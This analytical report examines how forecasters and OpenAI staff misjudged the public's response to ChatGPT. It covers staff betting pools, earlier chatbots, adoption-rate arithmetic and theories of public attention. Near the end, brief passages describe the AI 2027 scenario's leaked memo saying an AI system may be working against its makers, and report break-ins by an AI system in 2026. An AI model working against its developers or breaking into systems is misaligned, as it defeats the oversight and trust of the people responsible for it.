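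Kokotajlo's next scenario was *AI 2027*. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, his own group, the AI Futures Project, estimated that real progress had been roughly 65% as fast as the scenario described. That is a respectable result, but it concerns the technology far more than the public.

Two things suggest that the scenario's accuracy was more than luck. The first is its detail. Kokotajlo challenged anyone who held the story's errors against him to produce something equally detailed from 2021 that had done better, and such rivals are hard to find. The nearest is the reader's half-hour list, which correctly predicted AI passing the American bar exam and Musk returning to AI development in 2023, but badly underestimated how well models would do at mathematics in 2024. However, it was a list of separate guesses and covered the public's behavior much less.

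Second, Kokotajlo had a sound reason for expecting chatbots. He looked at models that could predict text and saw that the obvious next step for a company was to turn them into something people would enjoy talking to. He had no comparable reason for expecting the public to be excited in 2023 and bored in 2024. That prediction, which was wrong, reads more like the usual course of a technology fad.

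Kokotajlo thinks the best way to make unusually good predictions is to pay attention to the right subject while nobody else does, and then extrapolate in a fairly basic way. He doesn't claim that the reasoning in his 2021 scenario was exceptional. He recalls that people he knew at Anthropic and OpenAI thought the scenario was about right when it came out. But OpenAI's staff badly underestimated how many people would try ChatGPT in its first week.

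## What OpenAI itself expected in November 2022

Some OpenAI employees bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. They were at least as well placed as any outside forecaster, because they could try the product, knew the launch date and had to predict only seven days ahead. Nearly all of them guessed too low by a factor of ten or more.

### The bets

Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel described the betting pool in The Atlantic in November 2023. Tech Policy Press' *The Saga at OpenAI* notes that they had interviewed ten current and former employees, but only one of them mentioned the pool, according to the passage that Willison (2023) quotes. That employee said the highest guess was 100,000 users. The launch was so quiet that many employees who weren't directly involved, including some who worked on safety, didn't notice it.

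Hao's 2025 book *Empire of AI* gives a somewhat different account, in which the guesses range from a few thousand to tens of thousands of users, and OpenAI provisioned its servers for 100,000 as a safety margin. The other account describes 100,000 as a bet, so somebody may have mixed up the bet and the server capacity.

The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) describes a poll on OpenAI's internal Slack. Most predictions fell between 10,000 and 50,000 users. When someone suggested that ChatGPT might reach a million, others called this wildly optimistic. If this poll was the betting pool The Atlantic describes, either The Atlantic misreported the top guess or the million was a passing remark and not a bet. The accounts agree that a typical guess was in the tens of thousands at most.

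Altman's expectations are harder to establish. In January 2023 he said he would have expected "one order of magnitude less of everything", according to *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023). Taken literally, that means about 100,000 users in five days, the same as the top bet. In March 2025 he recalled in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* that many people had expected ChatGPT to flop, and that he had expected it to do well, but not as well as it did.

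Altman's messages on launch day, reproduced in Willison (2025), are better evidence because he wrote them before he knew the result. He wrote that "language interfaces are going to be a big deal, i think" and described people talking to a computer by voice or text to get what they wanted. In the same thread he called ChatGPT an early demo with many limitations. He was predicting success for language interfaces in general, and he gave no date or number.

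Accounts of the following weeks conflict. Altman told Stratechery that traffic rose and broke the servers every day, then fell every night, when colleagues would declare the craze over. He said that by the fifth day he recognised the pattern from start-ups he had advised. But Andrew Mayne, the host of OpenAI's podcast, recalled in a 2025 episode that Altman had told staff at the Christmas party that the excitement would die down. Altman may just have been calming people. That December he also asked Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, to delete a tweet announcing two million users, according to *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*, a New York Times article reprinted in Khaleej Times.

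OpenAI had not bought enough capacity for millions of users, which is better evidence of what it expected than anyone's later recollections. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, said on the podcast that OpenAI ran out of processors and database connections, and that "nothing was really set up to run a product". He told The Verge that he would not have scheduled the launch just before a winter holiday if he had known how big it would be.

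### Why the staff expected so little

OpenAI almost didn't release ChatGPT. Brockman told Kahn that early testers hadn't taken to it as the company had hoped, because they weren't sure what to talk to it about. OpenAI then tried to build expert chatbots for particular professions but lacked the right data to train them. Brockman told Forbes, in an interview Willison quotes, that "none of us were that enamored by" the general chatbot. OpenAI went back to it in November, after the specialised versions had failed to catch on internally and image generators such as Stable Diffusion had drawn much attention to AI. The New York Times reports that some executives feared a rival would release a chatbot first.

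Doubts lasted until the night before the launch. Mark Chen, now OpenAI's chief research officer, recalled on the podcast that Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, asked the model ten hard questions that night and found perhaps five of the answers acceptable.

Inside knowledge also made the staff's forecast worse, because they had a much better model to compare ChatGPT with. Altman told Stratechery that OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 around August 2022, and that people who were used to it no longer thought much of GPT-3.5. Most of the public had never used anything like either model. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, made a similar point in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023), a set of interviews for MIT Technology Review. She said the staff worked on the models so much that they forgot how surprising outsiders could find them.

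An early test was more encouraging. The Verge reports that the team gave a prototype to about 50 friends and relatives, and that Turley emailed each of them every day. Liam Fedus, one of the developers, recalled that roughly 10%, or about five people, used it daily. Two testers, both company founders, talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day. Five regular users were too few to support a forecast for the whole public. A private test could also show only whether people kept using the product, while the number of users in the first week depended on how many others they told about it.

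### What was new about ChatGPT

OpenAI had already been selling programmers access to similar models, including GPT-3, which came out in 2020, and InstructGPT, which came out in January 2022. Jan Leike, who led the company's work on getting models to do what users want, told Heaven that the same basic models had been available for almost a year before ChatGPT. John Schulman, a co-founder, said that the earlier models and ChatGPT did not differ substantially in raw ability on standard tests.

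Fedus said that training on sample conversations had helped a great deal. Schulman said that ChatGPT was better at working out what a user meant, and that the user could correct it in the next message. With the earlier models, people often had to word a request carefully to get a useful answer.

The remaining difference was that ChatGPT gave the general public a free page designed for conversation. Programmers had used the earlier models through an interface for connecting them to other software, or on a test page called the Playground. Altman recalled that some developers used the Playground just to chat, which was one reason OpenAI built a proper chatbot.

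OpenAI released another model, davinci-003, at about the same time as ChatGPT, and VentureBeat covered both on the day ChatGPT launched. Davinci-003 also belonged to the GPT-3.5 series, and OpenAI had also trained it on human feedback. But OpenAI offered it to programmers, and hardly anyone outside the field heard of it.

OpenAI changed the training, the interface and the price together, so the launch alone can't show how much each contributed to ChatGPT's popularity. Leike, one of its developers, wondered aloud to Heaven what was driving that popularity and said, "We don't know."

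### The chatbots people had already met that year

The public had come across several other language models in 2022, and they give some idea of which changes mattered.

| System | Made for | Who could use it | Public response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's LaMDA | Conversation | Mostly Google's own staff | Worldwide news about one engineer's claim |
| Meta's BlenderBot 3 | Conversation | The public | Little interest |
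| Meta's Galactica | Scientific writing | The public | Criticism, and withdrawal after three days |
| OpenAI's davinci-003 | Following instructions | Programmers | Little notice outside the field |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT | Conversation and following instructions | The public | A million users in five days |

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, said publicly that LaMDA was sentient, and newspapers printed parts of his conversations with it. A forecaster could have learned from this that a fluent chatbot can make a very strong impression, even on someone who tests such systems for a living. But most readers couldn't try LaMDA, so they argued about Lemoine's judgement instead. His later warnings were closer to what worried the public. Fortune (2023) quotes him as writing that unscrupulous people could use this technology to spread misinformation and political propaganda, but ChatGPT had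 already been out for three months by then, so this was not a forecast.

Meta released BlenderBot 3 that August. The New York Times (2023) reported that it told users Donald Trump was still president and called Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, "creepy". Lifeboat Foundation's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* quotes LeCun as saying that people found it boring "because it was made safe". For example, it changed the subject when anyone asked about religion.

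Caution can't fully explain BlenderBot's failure. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reports that BlenderBot made racist comments and that Meta left it online, so it doesn't seem to have been strictly controlled. ChatGPT itself refused many requests. A likelier reason is that BlenderBot could only chat, whereas in ChatGPT's first 24 hours, according to Kahn, people had it debug code, write a cookie recipe and do their homework. BlenderBot's failure shows that an open chat page was not enough to attract a crowd.

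Christina Kim, a researcher on the ChatGPT team, told The Verge that the team had expected either total indifference or active contempt. A harsh reaction was reasonable to expect after Galactica, a model Meta had designed to write scientific articles. It came out two weeks before ChatGPT, and Meta shut it down after three days of criticism. Galactica made things up, including a paper on the history of bears in space that someone had asked for. The same flaw most worried OpenAI about its own chatbot, which Schulman said "likes to fabricate things".

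People were much more forgiving of ChatGPT. A Google employee told The Philadelphia Inquirer that OpenAI seemed newer than the large companies and had "fewer sins to pay for". The two products were also presented differently. Invented facts ruin a tool for scientists but matter less in a free preview people are playing with. Agarwal drew a similar distinction after Google and Microsoft introduced chatbots for search, where a single false answer became a big issue.

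Staff sceptics had these failures in mind, according to the New York Times. Microsoft had also withdrawn its chatbot Tay within a day of its launch in 2016, and when OpenAI demonstrated a chatbot at a Microsoft conference earlier in 2022, it attracted almost no interest. But OpenAI had a more encouraging precedent in DALL-E 2, its program for making pictures from written descriptions, which had been a hit with consumers that summer. Both DALL-E 2 and ChatGPT gave people something to show their friends, and Schulman remembered his Twitter feed filling up with screenshots of ChatGPT's answers. A forecaster who had compared ChatGPT with DALL-E 2 instead of other chatbots would probably have guessed higher.

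### How large the error was

ChatGPT had a million users after five days, ten times the highest bet for a full week. At the same average pace, it would have reached 1.4 million in seven days, 14 times the highest bet. The five-day figure was 20 to 100 times The Verge's typical range of 10,000 to 50,000.

The result lay outside the whole range of bets that The Atlantic reported, so averaging them would not have helped. When a large group all err in the same direction, they usually share a mistaken assumption, and here the staff seem to have assumed that the public would judge GPT-3.5 as they did. The bets don't show how confident anyone was, because each person gave only one number. Someone who guessed 20,000 may still have thought a million was possible.

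Errors of this size are easy to make when a product spreads by word of mouth. In an invented example, suppose 20,000 people try a chatbot on the first day, and each day's new users bring in the next day's. If each brings in one other person, the total after five days is 100,000. If each brings in 2.3 people, it is about 975,000. A forecaster would have to know how many people the average user would bring in, which nobody could measure before the launch.

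On the five points, what OpenAI's staff expected before the launch scores as follows.

| Point | What OpenAI's staff expected | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Route | A free chatbot open to everyone | Hit |
| Speed | A slow start, with time to study the results after the holidays | Miss |
| Breadth | Tens of thousands of users, or at best a solid following | Miss |
| Risk concern | Indifference to the product or contempt for it | Silent |
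| Persistence | No view on how long interest would last | Silent |

The hit deserves little credit because the staff were describing their own plan. This report rates them silent on risk concern because contempt for a bad chatbot is different from worry about AI. Agarwal said they hadn't seen the model as a completely new risk, and Schulman admitted he had underestimated how much people would care about the model's politics.

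OpenAI's staff had used ChatGPT and were still wrong by a factor of ten about the following week, so nobody should expect earlier writers, such as Bostrom in 2014 or the Stanford panel in 2016, to have foreseen the scale or timing of such a launch.

The difficulty of predicting ChatGPT's first week is a weaker excuse for writers who were wrong about the general direction. On the day his colleagues were betting on tens of thousands of users, Altman correctly said that language interfaces would matter, and Kokotajlo had expected popular chatbots more than a year earlier. Neither needed to know how the first week would go. Yudkowsky's 2014 projection that society would treat each advance as one more press release was about how people respond to AI in general, so the difficulty of predicting one product's first week doesn't excuse it.

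## What the forecasts missed in common, and why

Of fourteen forecasts and stories written between 1946 and 2022, eight correctly anticipated that large numbers of ordinary people would take notice of AI, but only two anticipated that the reaction would build within months. The table compares the scores of all fourteen, in date order.

| Case | Route | Speed | Breadth | Risk concern | Persistence |
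|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A Logic Named Joe", 1946 | Hit | Partial | Hit | Partial | Miss |
| De Garis, 2005–2008 | Partial | Miss | Hit | Hit | Hit |
| Goertzel and Pitt, 2012 | Silent | Hit | Hit | Partial | Silent |
| "Friendship Is Optimal", 2012 | Partial | Partial | Hit | Partial | Hit |
| *Her*, 2013 | Hit | Hit | Hit | Silent | Silent |
| *Superintelligence*, 2014 | Miss | Miss | Hit | Partial | Partial |
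| Yudkowsky's projection, 2014 | Miss | Miss | Miss | Partial | Miss |
| Stanford panel, 2016 | Partial | Partial | Hit | Hit | Hit |
| *Life 3.0*, 2017 | Miss | Silent | Miss | Miss | Silent |
| PwC, 2017 | Partial | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Yudkowsky's fire alarm essay, 2017 | Silent | Silent | Partial | Partial | Silent |
| McKinsey, 2018 | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
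| Kokotajlo, 2021 | Hit | Partial | Hit | Partial | Partial |
| OpenAI's staff, 2022 | Hit | Miss | Miss | Silent | Silent |

Breadth has the most hits, eight, but it is also the easiest point to get right, because a story about a machine that nobody notices is hard to make interesting. Speed has the most misses, four. Persistence has the most silent scores, seven, mostly because the stories end and the bets cover only a week. Risk concern has seven partial scores. Most writers who considered the public's fears expected some unease, but they limited it to a few people or predicted the wrong worry. McKinsey and PwC, which were forecasting economic output, account for nine of the twenty silent scores.

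In 2023 a popular consumer product and widespread worry about AI arrived within months of each other. None of the cases anticipated both. Leinster, Jonze, Kokotajlo and OpenAI's staff expected people to encounter AI through a consumer product, but the worry in their versions is narrow or absent. De Garis and the Stanford panel anticipated the worry, but they expected robots and cars to shape opinion.

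Of the 14 cases, four have a hit on route and two have a hit on risk concern, but none has both. This could easily be chance rather than a shared blind spot. If the hits fell at random, the probability that both risk-concern hits would land among the ten cases without a route hit is (10/14) × (9/13), or about 49%.

### Five explanations

One explanation is that forecasters watched what machines could do and neglected what companies would sell. This fits de Garis well, since he derived the public's mood from the gap between machines and people and gave almost no weight to the product's price or how people would get it. It doesn't fit Kokotajlo, who followed the abilities of language models as closely as anyone in 2021. That led him to the chatbot because he also asked what a company could make from a program that predicts text. Attention to capability seems to mislead only forecasters who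 never ask what companies could make with it.

Some writers assumed AI would be developed in secret. In Tegmark's story, the public can't react to Prometheus because it doesn't know Prometheus exists. But Yudkowsky's 2014 projection, in which each breakthrough gets a press release, has more misses than Tegmark's story.

The idea that forecasters expected robots to cause the fear fits the Stanford panel, which thought self-driving cars would do the most to shape public opinion of AI. It doesn't fit Kokotajlo, who had no robots in his story and still left out the fear of losing work. The explanation is also weakened because the two forecasts that correctly anticipated concern about risk, de Garis's and the panel's, gave the most weight to machines with bodies. Thinking about robots may have led de Garis to expect a slow reaction, but both he and the panel still expected people to worry.

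Stefan Schubert has proposed a more general error, "sleepwalk bias", the tendency to underestimate how much people will do to avoid a disaster they can see coming. Yudkowsky's 2014 projection fits, as does Hobbhahn's story, in which people forget an AI-designed virus within days. De Garis is an exception, since the public in his scenario starts a world war. But Schubert's bias is about action, and Americans have so far worried about AI much more than they have acted on the worry. A 2021 scenario in which a nervous public changed very little would therefore not have underestimated the public's response.

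The last explanation is that few forecasters asked how the public would respond. McKinsey counted firms and had no reason to model how people would feel. That explanation doesn't cover OpenAI's staff, who did ask how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week and were wrong by a factor of ten.

If we sort the table's thirteen misses by their most likely cause, no cause accounts for more than four. Secrecy explains four, three by Tegmark and one by Bostrom, on route. The assumption of a passive public explains Yudkowsky's four. Thinking about physical machines probably explains why de Garis and Bostrom were wrong about speed. OpenAI's staff made their two misses because they judged the chatbot against a better model. Leinster's miss, on persistence, comes from a plot in which the repairman has to unplug Joe. Someone else might sort a few of these differently, but it would be hard to attribute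 half of them to any single cause.

None of the five explanations covers the most likely cause of the public's worry. If the warnings of spring 2023 and the news coverage of them raised concern, forecasters needed to foresee that famous scientists and the heads of AI companies would tell the public to be afraid. Nearly every case instead derives the public's mood from how clever or useful the machines are, or how many accidents they have. Bostrom even had eminent scientists offering reassurance. Grace came closer with her remark about Stephen Hawking, and so did Muehlhauser, who expected policymakers to take their cue from prestigious scientists, though neither was writing a scenario about the public.

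### What earlier chatbots suggested

A forecaster who expected calm could point out that people had been talking to machines for more than fifty years without much alarm. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning a user's typed statements into questions. Some users confided in it, which disturbed Weizenbaum enough that he became a critic of his own field, but no public scare followed.

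Later systems reached far more people. Apple put its voice assistant Siri on the iPhone in 2011 and said in 2018 that people were actively using it on more than 500 million devices. Amazon launched Alexa in 2014 and had sold over 100 million devices with it by early 2019. Microsoft released Xiaoice, a companion chatbot, in China in 2014, and its developers later reported 660 million users.

Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to turn such a record into a forecast. It estimates the chance that an event will happen on the next occasion as (s + 1)/(n + 2), where n is the number of past occasions and s is the number of times the event happened. With four systems and no alarms, the estimate is 1/6, or about 17%. This is rough, since the four systems differ greatly and someone else could compile a longer list. Still, even a forecaster who relied entirely on this record had no good reason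 to rule out alarm.

The record was also less misleading than it looks. It correctly suggested that huge numbers of people would happily talk to a machine, and that doing so would not frighten them, which was roughly right at first. Two weeks after ChatGPT's launch, Americans' concern about AI had hardly moved, and when it later jumped, most adults had still never used the chatbot.

The record lacked a warning from the top of the field that was too prominent for the public to miss. No scientist of Hinton's standing left Apple over Siri, and the heads of Amazon and Microsoft did not sign a statement comparing the risks of their assistants to those of nuclear war. Users also had little reason to imagine such a statement, because they mostly asked Alexa for music, timers and the weather. After five years of that, a user would not have expected the next talking machine to write a school essay.

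The base rate was reasonable for forecasting the product but poor for forecasting the politics around it. A forecaster could have noticed the difference in 2021 by checking what each system's builders were saying about it publicly.

### What a forecaster could have said about speed

In February 2023, Reuters reported the UBS estimate that ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in two months, and compared that with about nine months for TikTok and about thirty for Instagram. Both older apps had passed that mark by 2021, so a forecaster could have used their figures.

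Instagram, launched in October 2010, took 30 months to reach 100 million users, and TikTok's international version, launched in September 2017, took nine. The time therefore fell by a factor of about 3.3 in roughly seven years, halving about every four years (7 / log₂(3.3) ≈ 4). If that trend continued for another five years, a product launched towards the end of 2022 would take just under four months (9 × 2^(−5/4)).

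Going by the UBS figure, four months would be twice as long as it should be, but it could be nearly exact if the New York Times' sources were right that ChatGPT had a little over 30 million users after two months. Either way, it is much closer than the years of household robots that de Garis had in mind.

The method isn't very good, though, because a line through two points always fits perfectly, and these two are famous successes that people picked out afterwards. Pokémon GO, which came out between them in 2016 and grew faster than ChatGPT, is far from the line. ByteDance also spent heavily on advertising TikTok, which partly explains why it took only nine months. A careful forecaster would have given a range rather than a precise figure, and said that if an AI product for the general public caught on, it could reach 100 million people in anywhere from a month or two to a year.

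A forecaster could have correctly predicted how quickly people would start using AI without knowing anything about the technology, but would have had to think of it as an app. Someone who thought of AI as a robot or a factory system would have looked up how fast people bought cars or firms installed computers, and predicted that adoption would take decades.

Forecasters may be able to predict that some chatbot will become a sensation even when nobody can know which one. Suppose, for illustration, that companies launch 30 public chatbots over several years and each has a 3% chance of becoming a sensation. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60%. A forecaster with these numbers should expect a sensation at some point but bet against every launch, including the one that succeeds. OpenAI's employees were guessing about one launch, which is much harder than guessing whether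 any chatbot would become a sensation that decade.

The arithmetic also doesn't measure worry. Instagram and TikTok reached 100 million people without causing alarm like that of spring 2023, and fears about them took years to develop. A forecaster who used social media to predict how fast a chatbot would spread might also have predicted a slow backlash, which would have been wrong.

### The song experiment

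The best evidence that nobody can reliably predict hits comes from music. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) begins with the puzzle of why experts routinely fail to predict hit songs, books and films, even though these do so many times better than average that they seem different in kind.

The three researchers built a website called Music Lab, where 14,341 participants could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by little-known bands. The site randomly assigned each person to one of two conditions. People in the independent condition saw only the names of the bands and songs, while those in the social condition also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song.

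The researchers then divided the social condition into eight "worlds". Every world began with all download counts at zero, and its visitors saw only the downloads made in their own world. Normally we see only one outcome, so when a song becomes a hit, we can't tell whether it was bound to. Here the same 48 songs competed eight times, with similar audiences. If quality alone decided success, the eight charts should have come out nearly the same.

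Popular songs were more popular in the social worlds than in the independent condition, and unpopular songs were less popular, but which songs became popular differed from world to world. In the experiment's first run, 7,149 people saw the songs in a grid in random order. In the second, 7,192 people saw them in a list with the most downloaded at the top, which made the influence of other people stronger. The songs' success was both more unequal and less predictable in the second run.

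Quality still affected how well a song did. Salganik and colleagues measured it by a song's share of downloads among people who couldn't see what others had chosen. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any result was possible for those in between. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown", by the band 52metro. It ranked 26th out of 48 for quality, but finished first in one world and 40th in another.

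People heard about ChatGPT in much the same way, through screenshots of what others were doing with it. If November 2022 could be rerun eight times, ChatGPT might in some runs gain only a solid following among programmers, and another company's chatbot might break through a year later. The comparison is imperfect because the 48 songs were close substitutes for one another, while ChatGPT had no rival of similar quality that was free and open to anyone. ChatGPT was probably more like one of the best songs, which seldom flopped, than like "Lockdown".

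The experiment is a good reason to excuse forecasters for not naming the product or the month, but not for expecting no hit at all, since a song topped the chart in each of the eight worlds.

### Two theories of public attention

Political science is the obvious place to look for a theory of the public's worry about AI, as opposed to its use of AI. Two well-known theories were available long before 2022, and a forecaster could have applied either to AI.

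Anthony Downs, an American economist, published the first in 1972 in an essay on the environment called "Up and Down with Ecology". He argued that public attention to a domestic problem usually passes through five stages:

1. In the pre-problem stage, the problem exists and may alarm experts, but the public pays little attention.
2. Some dramatic event brings alarmed discovery, together with euphoric confidence that society can solve the problem.
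3. People realise what real progress would cost, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem.
4. Interest gradually declines as people become discouraged or bored, and another problem takes its place.
5. In the post-problem stage, the issue gets only occasional bursts of attention, though the agencies and programmes that it gave rise to often survive.

*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985), by the political scientists Guy Peters and Brian Hogwood, looked for this pattern by comparing public concern about various issues with the government's organisational activity on them. This activity peaked when concern was highest or in the period just after.

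Concern about AI has been level for three years on the Pew Research Center's measure. Anyone applying Downs's issue-attention cycle in the summer of 2023 would have predicted that concern would fade within a year or two. The cycle also includes a period of euphoria, when the public is confident of solving the problem, but nothing in the 2023 polls suggests that Americans felt that way.

Downs was writing about attention, so salience is the better test of his theory. Gallup's open question shows no rise in salience, and so nothing that could later fall. On that measure AI never left Downs's first stage, in which experts are alarmed and the public is busy with other things. The theory fits this result, but only because it does not explain the jump of 2023.

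The organisational half of the pattern fits that year better, since the British summit and President Biden's executive order came within months of the jump in concern, as Peters and Hogwood would have expected. It fits 2026 less well, because company employees and state legislators called for a slowdown without any new peak in national concern.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones proposed the second theory, punctuated equilibrium, in their 1993 book *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*. Politicians and officials can deal with only a few issues at a time, so they leave most to small groups of specialists, who share a favourable image of the subject and keep policy stable. Criticism has little effect for years. Then the image changes, opponents take the issue to new venues such as courts, committees or state governments, and each success attracts more attention and more opponents.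 Policy changes a great deal in a short time, then becomes stable again in a new form. One of their main examples is US nuclear power, which went from a symbol of progress to a symbol of danger and lost its protected position in Washington.

The shape matches the American figures much better than a gradual rise does. If concern had climbed steadily from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in June 2026, it would have been about 41% in early August 2023, but it had already reached 52% by then. A forecaster who knew this theory could have written in 2021 that opinion of AI would probably stay flat and then shift abruptly. For the general public, that would have been a better forecast than de Garis's mounting alarm or Grace's gradual escalation.

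The match is limited evidence, because six polls can't distinguish a step from many other shapes. Baumgartner and Jones were also explaining policy, and American policy since 2023 looks less like a punctuation, since President Trump revoked the one large federal order. The number of venues did grow, as school boards, a data protection authority, a writers' union and state legislatures each took up some part of the subject.

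The plateau also looks closer to a coincidence than to an equilibrium of this kind, in which something pushes opinion back whenever it moves. The national figure stayed level because rising concern among adults under 30 roughly cancelled out falling concern among those aged 50 to 64. If concern stops falling in the older group but keeps rising in the younger one, the plateau will end without any dramatic event.

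### Forecasts of attention made after 2022

People who forecast the public's reaction today can learn from the reaction to ChatGPT. In the largest test so far, the AI Digest, a publication that explains AI progress, asked 421 people in a survey to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, analysed the results.

For one question, forecasters predicted what percentage of Americans would name computers or advancing technology, a Gallup category, as the country's most important problem. The figure was about 0.4% at the time of the survey. The median forecast was 2% and the outcome was 0.625%, or 20 people versus about six in a poll of 1,000. A forecast of no change from the 0.45% average for March to December 2024 would have been wrong by less than 0.2 percentage points, about an eighth of the median forecast's error.

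The same people were much better at predicting the technology. They expected the best model to score 40% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, and it scored 40.7%. They underestimated revenue, with a median forecast of $16 billion for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, against an actual $30.4 billion. They also overestimated how many people would call AI the nation's main problem. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario was likewise more accurate about technology than about politics.

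Epoch AI warns against reading too much into the salience result, because many respondents probably chose a round number such as 1% or 2% without much thought. Those who went above 5% had clearer reasons, and some of them expected job losses and safety fears to make AI a higher public priority. The sample may also have affected the result, because the AI Digest recruited mainly through its newsletter and X account, and three-quarters of the respondents saw more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something as bad as extinction. People with that view may find it hard to believe that others will keep ranking AI below the price of groceries. Yudkowsky had warned in 2014 against this kind of forecast, in which events persuade everyone else to share the forecaster's opinion.

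Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, also thought her salience forecast had been somewhat too high. For December 2026 she still gave a median of 2%, with a 20% chance of 1% or less and a 20% chance of 7% or more. The Gallup category has stayed at or below 1% into the autumn, so the result looks likely to fall near the bottom of her range. She called the measure awkward and said she would rather know AI's typical rank among the issues people care about, but she knew of no regular poll that measures this.

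Cotra made a second forecast about opinion. A poll by the political data analyst David Shor had found optimists about AI ahead of pessimists by 4.4 points, with 24% unsure, and she expected much the same lead at the end of 2026. Yet in the Pew Research Center's February survey, people who thought AI would be bad for society outnumbered those who thought it would be good by 24 points. Both polls could be accurate, because the result depends heavily on the question, and optimism can cover a person's own life as well as society. A forecaster who says only that the public will "turn against AI" could cite the Pew result as confirmation and ignore Shor's.

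The most detailed later scenario is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025). It credits Kokotajlo's earlier scenario with predicting models that reason step by step in writing, the use of more computing power when a model answers, sweeping controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. It leaves out what was arguably the earlier scenario's best forecast, that hundreds of millions of people would talk to chatbots. The mid-2025 entry in *AI 2027* includes one claim about the public, that AI agents would struggle to find widespread use, which the AI Futures Project later marked correct.

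In AI 2027, the public becomes important in late 2026. By then the usual view of AI has gone from "maybe the hype will blow over" to "guess this is the next big thing", many people fear for their jobs, and 10,000 of them protest in Washington. In July 2027 OpenBrain, the scenario's leading company, has a net approval of −35%, although one American in ten regards an AI as a close friend. That October, the New York Times receives a leaked memo saying that the company's newest system may be working against its makers. The story sets off a huge backlash, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem.

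This corrects several faults in the 2021 scenario. The fear of losing jobs, which Kokotajlo had left out, now comes first. People use AI even though they dislike it, as Americans do. The backlash begins with an insider's warning in the press, which is closer to the most likely cause of the 2023 jump than anything in the fourteen earlier cases.

The scenario included an anti-AI protest of 10,000 people in Washington in "late 2026". No such protest appears to have made the news by early December, though the year has a few weeks left. On 20 October 2026 activists held a walkout in 50 American cities and on college campuses to demand a freeze on AI development. The organiser was Irreplaceable, a non-profit that climate activists, civil rights leaders and national unions had founded that August. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) counted about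 two dozen people at the San Francisco rally. If all 50 cities had drawn crowds of that size, the total would have been about 1,200, though some rallies may have been much larger.

A milder version of the scenario's leak also happened in the summer of 2026, with the break-ins by an AI system and the public warning from AI companies' employees. The figure for the Gallup category did not change. It is harder to say whether general concern rose, because the Pew Research Center had finished its interviews for the year in June.

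These forecasters have so far overcorrected on salience. The earlier writers mostly made a different error, underestimating how many people would say they felt uneasy when asked. The AI Digest's survey didn't include a question about unease. A forecast that the Pew Research Center's measure would stay at about 50% would have been right in 2024, 2025 and 2026.

Some larger forecasts have yet to resolve. In June 2025, two months after *AI 2027* came out, Metaculus opened a question, *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology* (2025), on the share who would name AI or advancing technology as the most important problem in January 2028. The 136 forecasters put it at 19.3%. To get there from 1% in December 2026, the share would have to double about every three months. Terrorism rose faster than that in the autumn of 2001, from almost nothing to the top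 of the list within weeks, but that was in response to the attacks of 11 September.
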